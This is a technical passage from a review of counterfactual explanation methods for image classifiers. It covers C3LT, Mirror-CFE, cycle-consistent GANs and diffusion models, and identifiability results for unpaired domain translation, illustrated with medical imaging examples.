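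$$z_x=E(x),\quad z'=g(z_x),\quad x'=G(z'),\quad z_{\text{cyc}}=h(z'),\quad x_{\text{cyc}}=G(z_{\text{cyc}}).$$

Here $x'$ is the counterfactual and $x_{\text{cyc}}$ is the result of the round trip. Khorram and Li also allow $g$ and $h$ to act several times in a row, which gives intermediate images, but they found one step sufficient.

Training minimises four losses, with the weights that they used for the digits and clothes:

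$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prx}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}+0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The classification loss, $-\log f_{c'}(x')$, is small when the classifier gives the target class $c'$ a high probability, so it has the same role as the counterfactual loss in GANterfactual. The proximity loss contains the direct distance $\|x-x'\|_1$ that CycleGAN lacks, plus two terms that favour sparse and local changes. The adversarial loss penalises $x'$ and $x_{\text{cyc}}$ when a discriminator classifies them as generated. The same losses apply in the other direction, where images of the target class pass through $h$ first and then $g$.

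The cycle loss compares both codes and images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}=\|z_x-z_{\text{cyc}}\|_1+\|x-x_{\text{cyc}}\|_1+\sum_{l}\|\hat f^{\,l}(x)-\hat f^{\,l}(x_{\text{cyc}})\|_1.$$

The last term compares the activations that the two images produce in selected layers $l$ of a trained classifier $\hat f$. It is less sensitive to small shifts than a pixel comparison is, and more sensitive to changes in shape and texture.

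CycleGAN's second generator receives only the counterfactual image, whereas C3LT's $h$ receives the code $z'$, not the image $x'$. If $z'$ holds a detail that $G$ does not render in $x'$, $h$ can still use it to restore the original code. C3LT therefore does not need the hidden signal that Chu and colleagues found in CycleGAN's pixels, but a successful round trip also implies less about what the counterfactual image contains.

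Encoding the counterfactual again can show whether the decoded image kept the details in its code. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) includes this check in its method, Mirror-CFE. The method uses the classifier's last layer of features as its latent space and moves an image's code in a straight line across the boundary between two classes. After the decoder $G$ turns the new code $z_k$ into an image, Mirror-CFE runs that image through the classifier's feature layers $F$ and penalises the distance $\|z_k-F(G(z_k))\|$. A detail that is in the code but missing from the image raises this loss, provided that the feature layers respond to it.

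### Digits, clothes and animals

Khorram and Li ran their numerical comparisons on handwritten digits (MNIST) and greyscale pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), both 28 by 28 pixels. They chose pairs of similar classes, such as 4 and 9 or coat and shirt, with about 6,000 training and 1,000 test images per class. Their classifier was 99.4% accurate on the digits and 91.5% on the clothes.

Two of their measures are simple. Validity is the flip rate, here the share of counterfactuals that the classifier assigns to the target class. Proximity is the average absolute difference per pixel,

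$$\text{Prox}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\|x_n-x'_n\|_1}{CHW},$$

for $N$ images with $C$ colour channels, height $H$ and width $W$. Lower is better.

They also introduced a measure called counterfactual transition (COUT). It starts with the original, $x^{(0)}$, and copies in pixels from the counterfactual in $T$ batches, with the most strongly changed pixels first, until the image has become the counterfactual, $x^{(T)}$. The area under the classifier's output for a class $k$ along the way is

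$$\text{AUPC}_k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{f_k(x^{(t)})+f_k(x^{(t+1)})}{2},$$

averaged over the test images. COUT is this area for the target class minus the area for the original class, and runs from −1 to 1. It is high when the first few batches are enough to change the decision, so it rewards counterfactuals that concentrate their effect in few pixels.

The competing methods were ExplainGAN, which trains a generator for each class together with a mask; the contrastive explanation method (CEM), which searches for a small perturbation of each image; counterfactual visual explanations (CVE), which replaces patches with patches from an image of the target class; and an ordinary adversarial attack. Khorram and Li also trained a CycleGAN. These are the results on the digits, with realism measured by Fréchet Inception distance (FID), where lower is better:

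| Method | COUT | Flip rate | Proximity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3LT | 0.948 | 99.9% | 0.072 | 22.83 |
| ExplainGAN | 0.927 | 99.7% | 0.074 | 41.12 |
| CycleGAN | 0.894 | 98.8% | 0.089 | 43.4 |
| CEM | −0.253 | 46.9% | 0.016 | 50.03 |
| CVE | −0.557 | 23.1% | 0.055 | 47.53 |
| Adversarial attack | 0.471 | 99.8% | 0.229 | 203.07 |

C3LT scores best on every metric except proximity, where CEM and CVE do better, so the paper's claim to outperform earlier work "across all metrics" is overstated. The paper discounts the proximity scores of CEM and CVE because most of the images they produce fail to change the decision. The comparison with ExplainGAN also needs some caution, since Khorram and Li found no published code and wrote their own version. The attack's proximity is poor partly because its settings allowed it to change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range.

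The CycleGAN row is surprising because a plain CycleGAN changed nearly all of the decisions on digits but fewer than 40% in the X-ray experiment, and it did not use the classifier in either case. This is probably because a 4 and a 9 differ in one obvious way, which a classifier with 99.4% accuracy must detect, while normal and cloudy X-rays differ in many ways and by degrees. So the advantage of training with the classifier depends on how closely the classifier's decisions follow the visible difference between the classes.

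Khorram and Li show that advantage more clearly with a classifier that they damaged on purpose. They trained it without any 9s, which left it about 89% accurate across all ten digits, and applied C3LT to images of a 4. The counterfactuals looked like sensible 1s when the target was 1, but they were uninterpretable when the target was 9, because the classifier had never learned what a 9 looks like. A CycleGAN would have drawn normal 9s regardless of the classifier. The uninterpretable 9s are evidence of faithfulness that a flip rate cannot provide, although they come from a few images and an extreme defect.

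The C3LT experiments on larger images used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels. When changing a rooster to a hen, C3LT shrank the comb and legs, enlarged the belly and mostly kept the background. But the experiments started from randomly drawn codes, so each "original" was itself a BigGAN image, $x=G(z_x)$, and contained only what the generator could draw. The ImageNet examples therefore do not test whether C3LT preserves the contents of a photograph.

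### How much the cycle term contributed

Khorram and Li added the losses one at a time and trained on the digits again:

| Losses | COUT | Proximity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.897 | 0.113 | 40.84 |
| + proximity | 0.935 | 0.076 | 33.40 |
| + cycle | 0.943 | 0.069 | 29.95 |
| + adversarial | 0.948 | 0.072 | 22.83 |

The proximity loss brought the counterfactuals a third closer to the originals, and the cycle loss brought them another 9% closer. In Oh and colleagues' experiments with change maps, the cycle loss also mattered less than a direct penalty on the size of the change. The difference in Khorram and Li's results may be exaggerated because they added the proximity loss first. Both losses discourage unnecessary changes, so the second had less left to correct, and Khorram and Li did not test the cycle loss without the proximity loss. They also added the cycle loss's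 three parts at the same time, so the results do not show whether comparing codes helped or whether the improvement came entirely from comparing images.

Another of their realism scores, IM1, got worse as they added constraints. IM1 is lower when a counterfactual resembles the target class more than the original class. It rose from 0.47 with the classification loss alone to 0.65 with the proximity loss added, and to 0.78 with the cycle loss added as well. Some increase is to be expected, because a 9 that keeps more of the original 4 will look less like a typical 9.

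Chowdhury and colleagues later tested C3LT as a competitor to Mirror-CFE. Of the five earlier methods they compared, they judged C3LT's images the most sensible, and its counterfactuals changed the classifier's decision on every digit. They then blurred the counterfactuals slightly, which should destroy an adversarial pattern but leave a visible change intact. The share that still changed the decision fell to 79% on digits and 87% on clothes, but stayed at 99% on microscope images of blood cells. The drop suggests that a pretrained generator gives incomplete protection against adversarial patterns, but it doesn't prove that the fifth of digit counterfactuals that stopped working were adversarial, because blurring could also erase a thin but genuine pen stroke.

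### A code that returns exactly

A made-up X-ray of four pixels, with brightness values 6, 6, 2 and 8, shows what a cycle on codes can miss. The left pair is lung, and the bright pixel at the far right is a pacemaker wire. The encoder stores the average of each pair, which gives the code (6, 5). The decoder draws both pixels of a pair at the stored average. $g$ adds clouding to the lung by adding 3 to the first number in the code, and $h$ subtracts 3 from it.

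| Stage | Code | Decoded pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Original, $z_x$ | (6, 5) | 6, 6, 5, 5 |
| Counterfactual, $z'$ | (9, 5) | 9, 9, 5, 5 |
| After the return, $z_{\text{cyc}}$ | (6, 5) | 6, 6, 5, 5 |

The cycle returns the original code exactly, so the loss on codes is 0, but the wire is missing from all three decoded images, including the one decoded before any change. An image from a patient with no wire and pixels 6, 6, 5, 5 has the same code and would produce the same counterfactual. A latent cycle can preserve only what the encoder captured, and some of that information may still be missing from the counterfactual if the decoder doesn't draw it.

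C3LT also compares the images, which detects the problem but cannot solve it. The original and its round trip differ by $|2-5|+|8-5|=6$. This decoder always draws the two right-hand pixels with the same brightness $a$, and $|2-a|+|8-a|$ is never less than 6. Because the encoder and decoder stay fixed, no choice of $g$ and $h$ can reduce the loss further. In a pixel-space CycleGAN, the same penalty would train the generators to keep the wire, or at least a hidden signal that lets them restore it.

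### What real encoders and generators lose

Cohen and colleagues observed this loss when they varied the size of their autoencoder's code. The ribs disappeared when the code was very small. A large code kept the ribs, but following the gradient then produced spotty changes that did not clearly alter the disease. A code detailed enough to preserve the patient's anatomy may therefore also allow meaningless changes. The researchers settled on 4,608 numbers for X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels, about one number for every 11 pixels.

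They also measured how encoding and decoding alone affect the classifier. With no shift, the average prediction fell by 0.12 for X-rays that showed the disease in question and by 0.04 for those that did not. For one classifier, the average prediction on X-rays with fluid around the lungs fell from 0.54 to 0.32, below the decision threshold of 0.5. Some decisions must therefore have changed without any shift, because the autoencoder had removed features that the classifier used. If a user compares the final image with the original X-ray, these losses appear as part of the explanation.

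For this reason, Cohen and colleagues make their maps of what changed by comparing shifted images with the unshifted reconstruction $D(E(x))$ rather than the original X-ray. This isolates the effect of the shift, but the maps then explain the classifier's decision on the reconstruction, which may differ from its decision on the original.

GANs pose a further difficulty because they come without an encoder. Khorram and Li trained one for their images of digits and clothes. The alternative, called inversion, is to search for the latent code whose generated image best matches the original. If that image lacks a feature of the original, either the search failed to find the right code or the generator cannot produce that feature.

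Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, found a way to tell these apart. They inverted only the later layers of a generator, which is easier than inverting all of it. Those layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, and others besides, so the whole generator can't produce any image that they can't. The method recovered generated images almost perfectly, so a large error on a real photograph suggests a limit of the generator rather than a failure of the inversion.

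On photographs of churches and bedrooms, the generators omitted entire objects, such as people and fences, rather than drawing them badly, and filled the space plausibly with something else. When Bau and colleagues gave the bedroom generator a photograph of a dining room, it turned a table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. Such a reconstruction can look quite realistic, so the user has no warning that something is missing. The generators were Progressive GANs, the type that C3LT used for clothes.

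Chowdhury and colleagues used an encoder when they ran C3LT on photographs of celebrities, with open and closed mouths as the two classes. C3LT changed the mouths correctly but did not necessarily preserve the person's identity. They show this with examples but do not determine whether the encoder lost the identity, the generator could not produce that face, or $g$ changed it.

Their own method had a related problem. The classifier's features lacked fine detail, so higher-resolution images came out blurry or artificial when decoded. They added skip connections, which carry detail from the encoder's earlier layers to the decoder, bypassing the code. Skip connections alone preserved so much that the image hardly changed. To get a useful counterfactual, they had to edit the detail these connections carried and restrict the edits to regions marked by a saliency map.

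The generator determines what can appear in a counterfactual. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can therefore be hard to tell whether a counterfactual reflects the classifier's decision boundary or the generator's biases. One partial check is to keep the generator fixed and change the classifier, as Cohen and colleagues did with one autoencoder and three X-ray classifiers. For one patient with an enlarged heart, the changes for one classifier lay mostly on one side of the heart, while those for another covered both sides. Since the autoencoder was the same, this difference must come from the classifiers, but anything the two explanations share could still come from the autoencoder.

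### A latent cycle in a diffusion model

*Cycle Diffusion Model for Counterfactual Image Generation* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a latent round trip to three-dimensional brain scans. Its model changes a scan to show the same brain at a different age, such as 49. "Counterfactual" refers only to this change in age, because the model does not explain a classifier. But the paper still tests what a cycle loss adds to a modern generator.

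An autoencoder first compresses the scan into a code $z_0$. A diffusion model then learns to remove noise from codes. Training mixes the code with random noise $\epsilon$ to give

$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where a smaller $\alpha_t$ means more noise. The network receives $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and a condition $c$, which consists of age and sex. Its prediction of the noise is $\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c)$, and the denoising loss is the squared error of this prediction. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean code, $\hat z_0(z_t,t,c)$.

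For the round trip, the network first estimates a clean code under a changed condition $c'$, written $\tilde z_0=\hat z_0(z_t,t,c')$. It then processes $\tilde z_0$ under the original condition. The cycle loss compares the result with the original code:

$$\ell_{\text{cycle}}=\|z_0-\hat z_0(\tilde z_0,t,c)\|.$$

The full objective has three parts, where $\tilde z_t$ is $\tilde z_0$ with noise added:

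$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c')\|^2+\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(\tilde z_t,t,c)\|^2+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{cycle}}\big].$$

As written, no part of this objective rewards a change of age. The first term trains the network to recover the noise added to the original code even though the condition gives the wrong age. A network that always recovered the noise perfectly would bring all three terms to zero and return the original scan as its own counterfactual. The model must have learned about ageing in an earlier phase, when Huang and colleagues trained it for 400,000 steps with each person's true age and sex. They then trained it with the cycle objective for only 2,000 steps.

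They trained on 21,051 of 27,066 scans of control subjects from four studies. To test the counterfactuals, they took 50 of the remaining scans, from people aged about 5 to 100, and raised or lowered the age by 10, 30 or 60 years where the result stayed between 0 and 100. A separate network estimated the age of each generated brain, and another classified its sex. The age error is the average gap between the estimated and requested ages. On real scans, the age network was off by 2.23 years on average, and the sex network was 88% accurate.

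FID here uses features from a network trained on medical images. The last measure, multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM), compares two images at several resolutions. Huang and colleagues average it over all pairs of *generated* scans, so a lower value means more variety. The average for real scans is 0.75.

| | Plain diffusion model | With cycle training |
|---|---|---|
| New scans: age error | 18.80 years | 15.39 years |
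| New scans: sex accuracy | 84% | 88% |
| New scans: FID | 35.50 | 35.46 |
| New scans: MS-SSIM | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Counterfactuals: age error | 9.71 years | 7.87 years |
| Counterfactuals: sex accuracy | 82% | 86% |
| Counterfactuals: FID | 90.12 | 91.86 |
| Counterfactuals: MS-SSIM | 0.822 | 0.805 |

The clearest gain is in age, where the error on counterfactuals fell by about a fifth. It fell for five of the six age changes and rose for the other, from 8.70 to 10.03 years. Realism hardly changed and was slightly worse for the counterfactuals. Huang and colleagues suggest that the cycle constraint makes the model follow its conditions more closely, but it is not obvious why it would, since the objective is lowest when nothing changes. They do not report results for a plain model given 2,000 extra steps of ordinary training, which would have shown how much the extra training contributed.

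Huang and colleagues introduced the cycle to preserve each person's anatomy, but none of these measures compares a counterfactual with the scan it came from. Zia and colleagues used structural similarity for that comparison and treated high values as good, whereas Huang and colleagues use it to measure variety. Sex accuracy covers one trait that should survive a change of age, and it improved by 4 points on a test built from 50 scans. The only other evidence of preservation is a set of images of one 79-year-old woman's brain, in which the fluid-filled ventricles shrink as the requested age falls. One could measure preservation by comparing the folds of the cortex before and after the change of age. Including the autoencoder's plain reconstruction in the comparison would separate what the compression lost from what the change of age altered.

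## What a perfect round trip proves

In practice, training never brings the cycle loss all the way down to zero. Supposing that it did shows the most that the round trip could ever guarantee. If $G$ turned two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ into the same image, $F$ would receive the same input both times and could return only one of them. With a perfect round trip, therefore,

$$G(x_1)=G(x_2)\;\Rightarrow\;x_1=F(G(x_1))=F(G(x_2))=x_2.$$

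If the cycle loss is zero, then $F(G(x))=x$, so $G$ never maps two different inputs to the same output, except perhaps on a set of images with probability zero. Likewise, $G(F(y))=y$, so $G$ can produce every image in $Y$. The two generators are therefore exact inverses, which rules out mode collapse.

A perfect round trip proves only that the translation is invertible. An invertible function can still move a feature or make it unrecognisable. A cipher, for example, makes a message unreadable, even though anyone with the key can restore it.

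For the three healthy and three diseased X-rays, the adversarial losses allow six versions of $G$ and six of $F$, which makes 36 combinations. The cycle loss reduces these to the six in which $F$ undoes $G$. But these six still include every version of $G$, even those that turn a patient's X-ray into one with another patient's ribs.

### Why there is more than one solution

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) proved the general result in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*, using measure-preserving automorphisms, which are invertible reshufflings of a domain's images that leave the overall distribution unchanged. For example, rotating a round, bell-shaped cloud of points about its center moves almost every point but doesn't change the cloud's distribution.

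Suppose that $G$ and $F$ have zero cycle loss and match both distributions perfectly, and let $\varphi$ be a measure-preserving automorphism of $X$. Now reshuffle the images before applying $G$, and undo the reshuffling after applying $F$:

$$G'=G\circ\varphi,\qquad F'=\varphi^{-1}\circ F.$$

The new pair is also a perfect solution. Since $\varphi$ leaves the distribution of $X$ unchanged, $G$ receives the same population as before and produces the same population of outputs. The round trip still returns every image, because

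$$F'(G'(x))=\varphi^{-1}\big(F(G(\varphi(x)))\big)=\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x))=x,$$

and the other direction works in the same way. The new solution also differs from the old one unless $\varphi$ changes nothing. If $G\circ\varphi$ equalled $G$, applying $F$ to both would give $\varphi(x)=x$.

Moriakov and colleagues also proved the converse, that every perfect solution arises in this way. Given two solutions $(G,F)$ and $(G',F')$, let $\varphi=F\circ G'$, which maps $X$ to $Y$ with one solution and back with the other. This is a measure-preserving automorphism of $X$, and $G\circ\varphi=G\circ F\circ G'=G'$. There are therefore exactly as many solutions as automorphisms, six in the case of three X-rays, and the objective does not favor any of them.

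The counterfactual loss that Mertes and colleagues added does not help choose between perfect solutions, because it averages a penalty over each generator's outputs, and the reshuffled generators produce the same outputs equally often, only for different inputs. The argument also applies in latent space, where one can reshuffle codes before $g$ and undo the reshuffling after $h$. C3LT's proximity loss can distinguish between such solutions, although its cycle loss cannot.

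Moriakov and colleagues show that such a reshuffling exists whenever the distribution has a continuous part or contains two images with equal probability. Many of these reshufflings are so discontinuous that a neural network could hardly learn them. But if a smooth, invertible generator can produce the images from normally distributed codes, every rotation of the codes gives a smooth reshuffling of the images. In *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, Shrestha and Fu (2024) prove under weaker assumptions that a continuous reshuffling exists whenever the density is continuous and positive throughout the domain, and the domain is in one piece without holes.

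These proofs show that wrong solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Moriakov and colleagues did see a CycleGAN learn to swap digits when they trained it to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits, and they also tested mirrored brain scans. They suspect that the networks' architecture is a major reason such failures are not more common.

### Mirrored ribs

A made-up X-ray with two numbers is enough to show what a wrong solution can look like. Let $o$ be the opacity, 1 if the lung is clouded and 0 if it is clear, and let $r$ be the position of the ribs relative to the average. In both groups of patients, $r$ follows a standard normal distribution. Let $X$ be the sick patients and $Y$ the healthy ones, and let the classifier look only at $o$. The correct translation to a healthy image is $(0,r)$, with the ribs left where they were. Now consider

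$$G(o,r)=(0,\,r(1-2o)),\qquad F(o,r)=(1,\,r(2o-1)).$$

For a sick patient with ribs at 0.7, $G(1,0.7)=(0,-0.7)$. $G$ removes the clouding but also moves the ribs to the mirror-image position. $F$ then restores both, since $F(0,-0.7)=(1,0.7)$. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the mirrored rib positions across all sick patients have the same distribution as those of healthy people, so no discriminator can detect the change.

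The identity loss does not detect it either. It tests $G$ on healthy images, where $o=0$ and $G(0,r)=(0,r)$, and it tests $F$ on sick ones, where $F(1,r)=(1,r)$. Only a direct comparison of $G(x)$ with $x$ separates the two translations:

| | Ribs kept | Ribs mirrored |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between distributions | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle loss | 0 | 0 |
| Identity loss, $G(y)$ against $y$ and $F(x)$ against $x$ | 0 | 0 |
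| Counterfactual loss | 0 | 0 |
| Average distance from $x$ to $G(x)$ | 1 | 2.60 |

Removing the clouding contributes 1 to the distance in both columns. The mirroring moves the ribs by $2|r|$, which averages $2\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx1.60$.

The flip rate is 100% for both translations, but someone who saw the mirrored counterfactual might wrongly conclude that the classifier looks at the ribs.

$G$ avoids a penalty from the identity loss only by treating the ribs of healthy and sick patients differently. A real generator that has learned to leave healthy patients' ribs unchanged will probably tend to leave sick patients' ribs unchanged too, because it processes both with the same weights, though the loss does not guarantee this.

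### Two penalties called identity loss

Moriakov and colleagues analyse what happens when the objective also includes an identity loss, but they define it differently from Zhu and colleagues. Their term compares each image with its translation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\|G(x)-x\|+\mathbb{E}_{y}\|F(y)-y\|.$$

This is the direct distance from Wachter and colleagues' definition, applied in both directions. The result therefore applies to systems with a direct distance penalty, such as the one Van Looveren and colleagues trained on faces, but not to the usual identity loss, which compares $G(y)$ with $y$.

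Let $\alpha$ be the weight of the direct penalty and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}$ the whole objective including it. Let $C$ be a number such that $\varphi^{-1}$ never moves two images more than $C$ times as far apart as they were. Moriakov and colleagues proved that

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}(G\circ\varphi,\varphi^{-1}\circ F)\le\max(C,1)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}(G,F)+2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\|\varphi(x)-x\|.$$

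If a reshuffling does not stretch distances, it can raise the loss by at most $2\alpha$ times the average distance it moves an image. In the rib example, the correct translation has a loss of $2\alpha$, so the mirrored one can have a loss of at most $2\alpha+2\alpha\times1.60=5.19\alpha$. The mirrored translation's actual loss equals this bound.

The bound limits how well the penalty can work. A reshuffling that mirrors every ribcage changes many pixels and adds a large penalty, but one that swaps pacemaker wires between patients changes few pixels and adds very little, even though a doctor would consider it a serious error. An imperfectly trained network could easily end up with an extra loss that small.

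The weight $\alpha$ cannot be raised indefinitely either, because the penalty also discourages the intended change. Moriakov and colleagues point out that translating between very different kinds of image, such as two types of medical scan, requires a small $\alpha$, and they advise against using CycleGAN for these translations in critical medical work. Their warning applies less to counterfactuals, because healthy and diseased X-rays are much more alike than images from two types of scanner, so $\alpha$ can be larger.

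A direct penalty is also better justified for counterfactuals than for other kinds of translation. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (Shrestha and Fu, 2025) notes that it is generally unclear whether the desired translation is the one that matches the distributions with the least total movement. Turning a photograph into a cartoon, for example, doesn't require the smallest possible change. But closeness to the original is part of the definition of a counterfactual, although pixel distance may be a poor measure of it.

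### A lesion in one of four places

In the rib example, a correct translation exists but is hard to find. In other cases, the correct translation makes a perfect round trip impossible. Suppose that each sick patient has one lesion, equally likely to be in any of four places, and that nothing else in the image indicates which. Four sick images that differ only in the lesion's position should become the same healthy image. But a perfect round trip never merges different inputs, so it requires four different healthy images.

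Specifying one of four equally likely places takes $\log_2 4=2$ bits. If $F$ always restores the lesion correctly, those 2 bits must be in the healthy image, because $F$ receives nothing else. Changing two pixels by at most one brightness level each is enough to hide them, because a greyscale image can store one bit in whether a pixel's brightness is odd or even. Specifying any one pixel of a 512 by 512 image takes 18 bits.

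The information does not have to be hidden in noise. Suppose a healthy image contains nothing but the position of the ribs, given as a percentile of the population, and that the ribs are distributed in the same way among sick patients. $G$ could remove the lesion and use the ribs to record where it was. In a coarse code, it assigns each of the four places a quarter of the scale and squeezes the patient's percentile into that quarter. In a fine code, it keeps the whole number of the percentile and does the same with the part after the decimal point. For a patient at percentile 50.60, the two codes give:

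| Place of the lesion | Ribs in the counterfactual, coarse code | Ribs in the counterfactual, fine code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.65 | 50.15 |
| 2 | 37.65 | 50.40 |
| 3 | 62.65 | 50.65 |
| 4 | 87.65 | 50.90 |

With either code, $F$ can recover both the place and the original percentile. From 50.65, for instance, it reads that .65 lies in the third quarter, so the lesion was in place 3, and then stretches that quarter back to .60. Over all patients, every percentile remains equally common, so the counterfactuals have exactly the same distribution as real healthy images. Both codes have zero cycle, identity and counterfactual loss. The coarse code visibly changes the patient's anatomy, while the fine code is a hidden signal. (A real generator could only approximate the fine code, which jumps at every whole percentile.)

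A direct distance penalty, which identified the correct translation in the rib example, does not solve this problem. The coarse code moves the ribs by 29 percentile points on average and the fine code by 0.29, so the penalty strongly favours the hidden fine code. A direct penalty can keep the visible anatomy in place, but the generator can still hide information in it.

If $G$ removed all the evidence of the lesion, $F$ would have to guess where to put it and would be right a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, $F$ would leave out the real lesion and add one elsewhere. That gives an error of $2B$, where $B$ is the total brightness that the lesion adds to the image, so the average error is $1.5B$. Drawing no lesion would give an error of only $B$, but the adversarial and counterfactual losses require $F$ to produce a sick image. Every hint of the location that $G$ leaves reduces the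 average error, so the cycle loss works against removing the evidence of disease.

If the surrounding anatomy predicts the location, the conflict is smaller. For example, if the lesion always appears beside an old scar, $F$ can put it back without a hidden signal.

The other direction has a related problem. A healthy person could develop a lesion in any of the four places, but $F$ produces a lesion in only one. With the fine code, someone at percentile 50.65 gets a lesion in place 3, and someone at 50.90 gets one in place 4. An imperceptible detail of the ribs determines where the lesion appears, even though the counterfactual looks like an explanation of why the classifier labeled this person healthy.

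### Matching the groups separately

Several recent results show how additional information can make the translation unique, at least when the correct translation is one-to-one. Shrestha and Fu use labels for characteristics that the translation should not change. If the labels are male and female, their method, diversified distribution matching, trains a single generator to translate men in $X$ into the distribution of men in $Y$, and women into the distribution of women, with a separate discriminator for each group. The method still needs no paired examples.

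To go undetected, a wrong reshuffling now has to preserve the distribution of every group. Suppose rib position is normally distributed around 1 in men and around −1 in women, with the same spread and equally many of each. Mirroring the positions around 0 leaves the combined distribution unchanged but swaps the distributions of men and women, which the separate discriminators would detect. Mirroring them around 1 would preserve the distribution for men but not for women.

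Shrestha and Fu call the requirement on the groups the sufficiently diverse condition. For any two separate, connected regions $A$ and $B$ of the domain, there must be at least one group in which the probability that an image lies in $A$ differs from the probability that it lies in $B$. A continuous reshuffling that changes anything must move some small region $A$ to a separate region $B$. It could preserve every group's distribution only if $A$ and $B$ were equally probable in every group, which the condition rules out.

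If a second feature, heart position, follows the same symmetric distribution in men and women, mirroring the heart leaves both groups' distributions unchanged, so the generator remains free to do it. To prevent this, the labels have to divide the patients in a way that leaves no such symmetry in any feature or combination of features.

More labels help. If the probability that any given pair of groups fails the condition is at most $\rho$, the theorem puts the probability of a unique translation with $I$ groups at no less than

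$$1-\rho^{I(I-1)/2}.$$

With $\rho=0.5$, two groups give a probability of 50% and four groups give 98.4%. The formula multiplies probabilities as if the pairs failed independently, although pairs that share a group may well fail together. A second theorem covers small violations of the condition. If the regions that violate it are at most $r$ across, and the correct translation never stretches distances by more than a factor of $L$, the learned translation is off by at most $2rL$.

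Shrestha and Fu tested their method on translations with known answers, such as turning each handwritten digit on its side. They measured the perceptual distance between the output and the correct image, where lower is better. Their method scored 0.11 on the digits, and a CycleGAN without identity loss scored 0.34. For translation between outlines of shoes and photographs of shoes turned on their side, the scores were 0.29 and 0.43. Labels contributed much to the digit result by giving the method each digit's identity, which CycleGAN tends to lose.

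The 2025 version replaces adversarial training with flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity that gradually carries each image from one domain to the other. These paths are usually straight, but when there are several groups, the paths of two groups can cross. The network then learns an average velocity at the crossing, which can send members of each group to the other's destination. Shrestha and Fu therefore let the network learn curved paths. They proved that the ideal form of this method also has a unique solution when the groups are sufficiently diverse.

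Their practical algorithm also assumes that the groups do not overlap at all, which conflicts with the diversity condition. For example, if two small regions contain only men and are equally probable among men, both have probability zero among women, so they have the same probability in every group. The uniqueness theorem therefore does not apply when the algorithm's assumption holds exactly, though the algorithm may still work well. When Shrestha and Fu used it to turn photographs of faces into cartoons, it matched the target distribution slightly better than their earlier method (an FID of 22.20 against 26.20). On a measure of similarity between each face and its cartoon, where lower is better, the two methods were practically equal, at 0.59 and 0.58, and CycleGAN scored 0.63.

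### Sparse changes and one known pair

Labels may not be available for every image. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) replace them with one correctly matched pair and an assumption about the translation's Jacobian, the table that records how strongly each output number responds to each input number. Most entries must be zero, and the rest must be arranged so that every input number has a set of output numbers whose only common influence is that input.

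Among all the invertible translations that match the distributions and reproduce the known pair, the method selects the one with the fewest nonzero entries in its Jacobian. The proof has three steps:

1. By an earlier theorem on separating mixed signals, the sparsest solutions can differ from the correct one only by swapping whole features and by changing the scale of each feature separately.
2. Matching the distributions restricts the changes of scale. Expressed as a percentile $u$, a feature is evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and a smooth function that keeps it so must have a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere. The only possibilities are $u$ itself and its mirror image $1-u$. This leaves a finite number of candidates.
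3. A randomly chosen pair eliminates all the wrong candidates with probability one. Mirroring leaves only the median where it was, so it contradicts any pair in which the feature has another value.

In the rib example, the mirrored translation is as sparse as the correct one, since each output rib position depends on one input rib position in both. Sparsity therefore cannot be used to tell them apart. One patient known to have ribs at 0.7 both when sick and when healthy is enough to rule out the mirrored translation, which would put them at −0.7.

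One pair was enough for the rotated digits, where the average error was 0.20, compared with 0.35 for diversified distribution matching and 0.60 for CycleGAN. Shrestha and colleagues used ten pairs for the shoes, which they attribute to imperfect sparsity and training. The perceptual distance was 0.32, compared with 0.29 for the method with labels. They also had to change the generator, because a standard normalisation layer adjusts each channel using the whole picture. This makes every output pixel depend on every input pixel, so the Jacobian cannot be sparse.

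### Whether a counterfactual can meet the conditions

All three uniqueness results assume that the correct translation is one-to-one and turns the distribution of $X$ exactly into that of $Y$. The lesion example violates the first assumption. The second often fails because the sick and the healthy are different people. Suppose the sick patients are older and their ribs average 0.5 instead of 0. The correct counterfactual leaves each patient's ribs alone, so the counterfactuals also average 0.5, and the discriminator can tell them from real healthy X-rays. $G$ has to move the ribs to match the distributions perfectly. The correct counterfactual is then not among the solutions, so a uniqueness result cannot recover it.

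Grouping patients by age could solve this problem, and hospitals usually know their patients' age and sex. But the method requires labels for the characteristics that should stay the same, and someone trying to explain a classifier may not know which those are. If the classifier relies on a hospital's printed letter, using the hospital as a label would train $G$ to keep the letter, and the counterfactual would hide the shortcut it was supposed to reveal. Similarly, grouping by age would make it harder to discover that the classifier uses signs of ageing.

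The sparse method needs at least one exact pair, which hospitals do not have. Scans from before and after an illness, like those of the 12 people in Oh and colleagues' study, also differ in the person's age and head position, and Shrestha and colleagues do not analyse such approximate pairs. A radiologist could remove the clouding from a few X-rays by hand, but the result would show the radiologist's idea of a healthy lung, which may leave out what the classifier responds to. Sparsity is also more plausible for a small lesion than for Alzheimer's disease, which changes much of the brain.

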